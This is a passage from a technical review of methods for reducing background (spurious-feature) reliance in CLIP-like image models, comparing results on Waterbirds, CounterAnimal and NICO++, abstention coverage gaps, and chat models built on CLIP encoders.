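Zaazou and Thomas's main results use a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the embeddings of a frozen encoder. They trained it on two versions of Waterbirds, one with 95% of the birds on their usual background and one with 100%. The second version contains no evidence about whether the bird or the background defines the class. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the same balanced test set.

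| Training | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, original encoder | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Fine-tuning of the whole image encoder | 72.6% | 23.8% | 70.3% | 19.4% |
| WiSE-FT | 67.0% | 22.0% | 67.3% | 21.7% |
| Data-matched control | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| Linear probe after anchor pre-training | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

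With the original encoder and the 100% version, training a probe on the labels gives worse results than using prompts. CLIP's worst-group accuracy falls from 51.3% to 24.5%. After anchor pre-training, the probe does equally well on both versions, presumably because the embeddings retain little of the background. CLIP's background sensitivity falls from 30.4 to 2.2.

The data-matched control trains on the same composites for the same time, but with an ordinary classification loss and the labels "waterbird" and "landbird". It shows how much of the gain comes from seeing birds on random backgrounds. For CLIP on the 100% version, this accounts for 47 of the 67 points gained, and the anchors add the other 20. That advantage varies with the starting model. With OpenAI's version of CLIP, the anchors added less than 4 points, reaching 91.1% compared with 87.4% for the control. The zero-shot results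 have no matching control. Training both encoders contrastively on the same composites, with species names as captions, would provide one.

Averaging over many backgrounds also matters less on Waterbirds than the theory implies. Worst-group accuracy was 87.1% with a single background per anchor (K = 1) and 92.1% with K = 16. The second phase seems to account for most of the improvement on this dataset, because matching many backgrounds to one fixed target forces the encoder to drop whatever changes between them.

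In a more extreme experiment, Zaazou and Thomas replaced the anchors with two random directions at right angles, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.2%, almost as high as with real anchors. But it was only 11.7% and 7.1% on two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal's real photographs, so an encoder can do very well on Waterbirds and still fail on other birds. They conclude that real anchors are needed to preserve the encoder's knowledge of anything beyond the training birds. That is probably right, but lost knowledge alone would leave average accuracy close to 50%, the level expected from guessing. Average accuracy on the two pairs was 23.1% and 14.7%, so the classifier must have been consistently wrong, perhaps because it still followed the background in real photographs.

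The encoder has to stay frozen after anchor pre-training. When Zaazou and Thomas then fine-tuned it on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, worst-group accuracy dropped sharply.

Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) changed much less of the model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*. They froze both encoders and trained only the final projections into the shared space. Their loss adds several terms to CLIP's own loss. Some terms pull together pictures or prompts of the same class and push different classes apart. Others separate the groups within a class, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water.

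| Training on Waterbirds | ResNet-50, worst group | ViT-L/14 (336-pixel input), worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 44.9% | 34.0% |
| Ordinary classification loss | 54.4% | 58.1% |
| CLIP's contrastive loss | 77.1% | 89.7% |
| Contrastive loss with the added terms | 77.5% | 89.7–90.5% |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 23 and 32 points by comparing the last row with the second. The added terms improve on the plain contrastive loss by at most 0.8 points. Most of the gains therefore come from the contrastive loss and from stopping training when worst-group accuracy on the validation set is highest, a rule used for all the trained models. This rule requires background labels for the validation pictures.

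The added terms had a clearer effect on the model's explanation maps, which estimate the parts of an image it relies on. For the ResNet-50, a measure of how well these maps overlap with the bird rose from 0.13 to between 0.50 and 0.59 in the worst group, while accuracy barely changed. Better maps therefore do not guarantee better predictions. This matters for methods that train on such maps directly. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026), for example, trains a Vision Transformer to shift its maps towards automatically generated masks of object parts, such as a bird's wings or long beak, and away from the background.

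### Finding the spurious feature before correcting it

Most of these methods require knowing in advance that the background is the problem. In *RAVL*, Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) try to find the spurious feature automatically in a CLIP-like model already fine-tuned on captioned pictures.

1. The method divides labelled validation pictures into regions and groups regions with similar embeddings. One group might contain flowers and another butterflies.
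2. It looks for groups whose regions often match a wrongly predicted class better than the rest of the picture does. It ranks these groups by how much accuracy differs between pictures with and without them.
3. It fine-tunes a new model with a loss that raises the affinity between a class name and the other regions of its pictures, and lowers the affinity between class names and the spurious regions.

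The model classifies with prompts alone at test time, but the search in the first two steps uses class labels from the test task, so the result is less strictly zero-shot than those from StarFT or from anchor pre-training without a probe.

Varma and colleagues built training sets in which a chosen object and class usually occurred together, so that they knew in advance which feature their search should find. For everyday photographs, they report results for the 106 cases in which the search found this planted feature with precision above 80%. Average worst-group accuracy was 31.0% after standard fine-tuning, 37.7% with the best competing method and 40.8% with their method. The 8.2% improvement they report over the best competing method is relative, and the absolute gain is 3.1 percentage points. The gain in ordinary use would probably be smaller, because the correction depends on a successful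 search.

The search also finds features that are not clearly spurious. The original CLIP ViT-B/16 classified fast food restaurants with 79.4% accuracy when a shop sign was visible and 31.2% when none was. People also use such signs to recognise restaurants, so someone still has to decide whether the model should ignore them.

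## How far do the reported gains carry over, and what do they cost?

The gains depend heavily on the model, the wording of the prompts and the dataset. RoboShot, which removes context directions suggested by a language model, raises a ViT-B/32's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 26.5 percentage points in one paper and by 13.0 in another. Both papers report the same final accuracy, but their starting accuracies differ. Suppressing the background can also make CLIP worse at recognising scenes. After one such treatment, its average accuracy on 24 kinds of scene fell from 89% to 27%.

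### RoboShot in three papers

The table collects the worst-group accuracies that three papers report for RoboShot on Waterbirds.

| Study | Model | Prompts | Zero-shot | RoboShot | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adila and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | Contrasts written by ChatGPT | 27.9% | 54.4% | +26.5 |
| Adila and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | The same | 27.3% | 45.2% | +17.9 |
| Adila and colleagues | ALIGN | The same | 50.3% | 41.0% | −9.3 |
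| Lu and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | Classes as "a photo of a landbird" | 41.4% | 54.4% | +13.0 |
| Lu and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | The same | 31.9% | 45.2% | +13.2 |
| Lu and colleagues | ALIGN | The same | 47.5% | 41.0% | −6.5 |
| Lu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | The same | 35.4% | 26.6% | −8.8 |
| Zaazou and Thomas | ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | Average of 40 templates, fixed contrasts | 51.3% | 58.0% | +6.7 |
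| Zaazou and Thomas | SigLIP 2, ViT-B/16 | The same | 50.9% | 54.8% | +3.9 |
| Zaazou and Thomas | ConvNeXt-W, LAION-2B | The same | 47.2% | 59.2% | +12.0 |

Three models appear in both of the first two papers. Their RoboShot results agree to one decimal place, but their zero-shot results differ by up to 13.5 points. The agreement suggests that Lu and colleagues either kept the original prompts for RoboShot or copied its results. If so, their 13.0-point gain may compare results from two different set-ups.

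Zaazou and Thomas removed the direction between "water background" and "land background" and boosted the one between "waterbird" and "landbird", without asking a language model for contrasts. Their 58.0% is the second-highest result in the table, but they used a different model and different prompts, and started from a higher zero-shot result. Ranking the results by gain wouldn't make them comparable, because the gain depends on the zero-shot result.

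The ranking of methods changes with the prompts that describe the background, even within one paper and for one model. The next table shows worst-group accuracies from Lu and colleagues for ViT-B/32, whose zero-shot result is 41.4%.

| Method | Prompts of the main comparison | Name of the background alone | "A photo with a spurious feature, …" |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIE (true backgrounds known) | 71.4% | 71.0% | 69.6% |
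| TIE* | 61.2% | 56.1% | 67.6% |
| PerceptionCLIP | 59.8% | 23.4% | 46.2% |
| Calibrated projection | 55.0% | 64.1% | 67.1% |
| RoboShot | 54.4% | 44.4% | 46.0% |

PerceptionCLIP does almost as well as TIE* in the first column but falls far below the zero-shot result in the second. RoboShot's gain shrinks from 13 points to 3 or 5. A lead of a few points in a single comparison is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

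### From Waterbirds to other pictures

Lu and colleagues also tried the methods on three specialised datasets. In the first, the task is to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, and some of the benign lesions have coloured patches next to them. In the second, the task is to tell whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, with the patient's gender as the non-core feature. The third is FMoW, whose satellite images are grouped by region of the world. The medical tests used BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, and the satellite test used ViT-L/14.

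| Method | Skin lesions, worst group | Chest X-rays, worst group | Satellite images, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 42.2% | 44.8% | 18.1% |
| Calibrated projection | 21.4% | 44.8% | 19.5% |
| PerceptionCLIP | 41.6% | 48.8% | 12.6% |
| RoboShot | 53.3% | 32.8% | 10.9% |
| TIE* | 61.1% | 50.2% | 19.8% |

Only TIE*, which Lu and colleagues developed, improves on zero-shot classification in all three, and its gain on satellite images is under 2 points. The other methods may have been at a disadvantage, because Lu and colleagues had to generate new prompts for datasets that a method's authors hadn't used. The X-ray groups also seem to be small. The zero-shot figure of 44.83% matches 13 correct answers out of 29, so a difference of a few points may reflect only one or two patients.

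Anchor pre-training, Zaazou and Thomas's method of training the encoder on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, carries over to real photographs. They tested it on two similar birds from CounterAnimal and on vehicles from NICO++. The table gives worst-group accuracy with prompts alone.

| Task | Model | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ConvNeXt-W | 47.2% | 71.6% | 24.4 |
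| Cars and trucks, real photographs | ConvNeXt-W | 56.5% | 63.1% | 6.6 |
| Waterbirds | SigLIP 2 | 50.9% | 59.1% | 8.2 |
| Bramblings and bulbuls, real photographs | SigLIP 2 | 36.3% | 56.7% | 20.4 |
| Cars and buses, real photographs | SigLIP 2 | 61.7% | 71.3% | 9.6 |

The gain on Waterbirds is a poor guide to the size of the gain elsewhere. The ConvNeXt model gains much less on real vehicles than on Waterbirds, but SigLIP 2 gains more on both real tasks. Trucks were a hard test because Zaazou and Thomas had left them out of the pre-training pictures.

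### Settings chosen with labels

Computing worst-group accuracy requires class and group labels, so someone with only unlabelled pictures can't use it to choose a method's settings. Some of the reported results depend on choices made this way. Yang and colleagues stopped training when worst-group accuracy on the validation set was highest. Molahasani and colleagues used a margin that gave the best worst-group accuracy on the benchmarks themselves, and Peng and colleagues reported their best round.

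Zaazou and Thomas tuned the competing methods for worst-group accuracy on labelled validation pictures, where the methods had settings to tune. This makes the comparison with their own method stricter, but the competitors might do worse for a user without those labels. Adila and colleagues extend RoboShot with label-free adaptation, which learns a projection from unlabelled pictures but also needs a labelled validation set of as few as 100 pictures.

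Li and colleagues chose λ for dual risk minimization using class labels but no pictures from new domains. On ImageNet, their choice of λ = 3 gave 63.2% on the shifted test sets, close to the 63.4% from the best value they tried.

### When context is good evidence

Li and colleagues illustrate the value of context with the example of detecting skis in a picture. Training on the average loss encourages a model to use the snow, which causes errors when skis are clearly visible in an unusual setting, such as a garage. A model trained for the worst case learns to ignore the setting, so it does badly when the skis are hard to make out, even if a ski slope would have been a good clue. Their method combines the two kinds of training because they expect objects to be unclear in some pictures and context to be right more often than wrong.

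A calculation with odds shows when the context should matter. In the first of the two invented collections, each with 100 polar bears and 100 brown bears, 90 polar bears and 10 brown bears are on snow, so snow favours "polar bear" by 9 to 1. In the second, 10 polar bears and 40 brown bears are on snow, so snow favours "brown bear" by 4 to 1. If the animal's appearance and the snow are independent within each class, their odds multiply.

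| Odds of a polar bear | From the animal alone | With snow, first collection | With snow, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 1,000 to 1 | 9,000 to 1 | 250 to 1 |
| Distant, blurred animal | 2 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 1 to 2 |

When the animal is clearly visible, the snow doesn't change the answer in either collection. When the animal is blurred, the snow makes the answer much more certain in the first collection and reverses it in the second. Both changes are correct given how common each combination is. The harm comes from applying the first collection's odds to the second, or from giving the snow so much weight that it outweighs a clear view of the bear.

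On Waterbirds, changing the background often changes CLIP's answer even though the bird stays the same. But removing all context is the wrong fix when objects are small or hidden. For example, in a test by Janouskova and colleagues, cropping images to the object lowered SigLIP 2's accuracy on Hard ImageNet by 17 points.

### What background-invariant training loses

Zaazou and Thomas tested whether CLIP could still recognise scenes after anchor pre-training on birds. They gave it bird-free pictures of the types of place used as training backgrounds, with prompts naming each type.

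| Class | Original CLIP | After anchor pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 76% | 94% |
| Waterbird | 68% | 75% |
| Ocean | 81% | 1% |
| Classroom | 93% | 0% |
| Rainforest | 79% | 5% |
| Pond | 90% | 41% |
| Windmill | 97% | 70% |
| Igloo | 93% | 81% |

Accuracy fell for all 24 listed types of scene, by an average of 62 points. Scenes dominated by one object, such as an igloo or a windmill, lost less accuracy than most, possibly because the encoder still recognises distinct objects. But sky (69% to 60%) and alleys (95% to 65%) also lost less than average. A class can also score highly because the model now gives that answer too often, and we can't distinguish between these explanations from the accuracies alone.

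The loss follows largely from the training, which rewards the encoder for giving a heron the same embedding whether it appears in front of an ocean or a classroom. The test covers only types of place that were used as training backgrounds, so the loss may be smaller for other scenes.

Zaazou and Thomas recommend the method for specialised uses such as identifying animals in wildlife camera pictures, and advise against it for tasks where the answer depends on the setting. In their example, the same arm movement could be a golf swing or someone hailing a taxi. Someone who needs both could keep the original encoder for scenes and use the altered one only for birds, but would then have to run two models.

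### Declining to answer more often for some groups

A classifier can avoid some errors by abstaining when its confidence is low. Sahoo and colleagues examined whether this leaves some groups without answers. They set one threshold for each model and confidence score so that the model would answer about 80% of a set of unlabelled pictures. They then applied that threshold to every group in the test set. Their main measure is the coverage gap:

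gap = share of all pictures answered − share answered in the least-answered group

The two confidence scores compared are the margin δ and the highest logit. The classifier makes the same predictions with either score, and the choice of score affects only which predictions are withheld. The Waterbirds results in the table use species names.

| Dataset and model | Gap, margin (points) | Gap, highest logit (points) | Worst-group error, margin | Worst-group error, highest logit | Overall error, margin | Overall error, highest logit |
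|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 13.3 | 4.2 | 28.1% | 26.1% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Waterbirds, LAION-2B ViT-B/32 | 22.0 | 4.0 | 25.7% | 25.4% | 7.3% | 9.2% |
| Waterbirds, SigLIP | 15.6 | 6.2 | 5.3% | 7.1% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| NICO++, OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 11.3% | 16.7% | 6.6% | 10.9% |
| NICO++, LAION-2B ViT-B/32 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 8.8% | 15.4% | 5.2% | 9.3% |
| NICO++, SigLIP | 9.6 | 5.3 | 2.6% | 9.1% | 1.9% | 5.8% |

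On Waterbirds, the gaps in answer rate are 2.5 to 5.5 times as large with the margin as with the highest logit. With the LAION model, for example, using the margin gives answers for 82% of all pictures but only 60% of those in the least-answered group. Using the highest logit spreads the answers more evenly but raises the overall error by about 2 points, with no clear change in worst-group error.

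On NICO++, where the groups are contexts such as grass and dim light, using the highest logit raises the error in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points and hardly changes the gap for OpenAI's model.

Why a group goes unanswered depends on where its scores lie. Let A be the probability that a random picture from the group has a higher confidence score than a random picture from outside it, and let π be the group's share of the data. The group's shortfall in coverage, averaged over all possible thresholds from answering nothing to answering everything, is

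(1 − π)(½ − A)

A group with 11% of the pictures and A = 0.3 would therefore fall short by 0.89 × 0.2, or about 18 points on average. A group with unusually high scores has A above ½ and gets more answers than the rest. Sahoo and colleagues prove that the gap is zero at every threshold only if the score is independent of the group.

### Comparison with random abstention

There is an easy way to make any confidence score independent of the group, which is to replace it with random numbers. All groups then get answers equally often on average, but abstaining no longer removes errors. Sahoo and colleagues therefore asked whether the highest logit does better than adding some randomness to the margin:

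noisy score = (1 − λ) F(δ) + λU

F(δ) is the margin's rank among the calibration pictures, scaled to between 0 and 1, and U is a random number in the same range. With λ = 0, pictures keep their order by margin, and with λ = 1 the order is random. The comparison uses 11 values of λ, with 20 random draws each. If some mixture has a smaller gap or a smaller overall error than the highest logit, and the other is no larger, then using the highest logit has no advantage over adding noise.

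On Waterbirds with species names, the highest logit passed this test for all three models. Its overall error was 2.1 to 3.3 points lower than that of a noisy margin with the same gap. On NICO++, it failed the test for OpenAI's model, and its error for the other two models was within 0.4 points of the noisy margin's. Most of its apparent fairness on NICO++ could have come from random abstention.

Testing only on Waterbirds would have led to a recommendation of the highest logit, which would have caused more errors for little or no benefit on pictures like those in NICO++. Tuning is unlikely to explain the reversal, because Sahoo and colleagues chose every setting on Waterbirds and then ran the test on NICO++ only once. The design of the datasets may explain it, since each context in NICO++ occurs with every category.

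Results also vary within Waterbirds. With OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14, using the highest logit still narrows the coverage gap by 18.8 points, but it raises worst-group error by 7.4 points. Using species names instead of the two plain names makes that model much more accurate but widens the margin's coverage gap from 26.8 to 31.8 points. This gap widened for three of the five models tested. A change that corrects many predictions can therefore leave the classifier's confidence at least as dependent on the group as before.

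### Chat models built on CLIP

Many chat models that accept pictures use a CLIP-like encoder. The language model can use only the image information that the encoder keeps, so it could have the same trouble separating an object from its background. It might instead learn to tell them apart, since a classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings can recognise birds on either background.

Wang and colleagues tested two 2023 chat models on CounterAnimal, with 20 easily confused labels to choose from. LLaVA-1.5 got 40.1% of the easy photographs right and 30.1% of the hard ones, a drop of 10.0 points. MiniGPT-4 dropped 8.3 points. Backgrounds that mislead CLIP therefore seem to affect these models too, although the hard photographs may also be harder in other ways.

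Both drops are smaller than the 15.1 points that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lost, but this doesn't show that adding a language model helps. Chat models can give a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to the background, such as failing to choose from the list. If such failures spoiled 40% of answers in both groups, a 15-point drop would shrink to 9 points with no change in how the model uses the background. The comparison with CLIP is also flawed because Wang and colleagues label its CLIP results as coming from the 20-label test, but those results are identical to the ones from the test with 1,000 labels.

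These two models are also far weaker than those of 2026. Newer evidence comes from Gavrikov and colleagues' pictures of objects with a misleading word written across them. On these pictures, the largest Qwen3.5 model named the object instead of the word far more often than the smallest did. Larger chat models may also cope better with misleading backgrounds, but a written word is easier to tell apart from an object than a lake is from the bird that usually swims on it.
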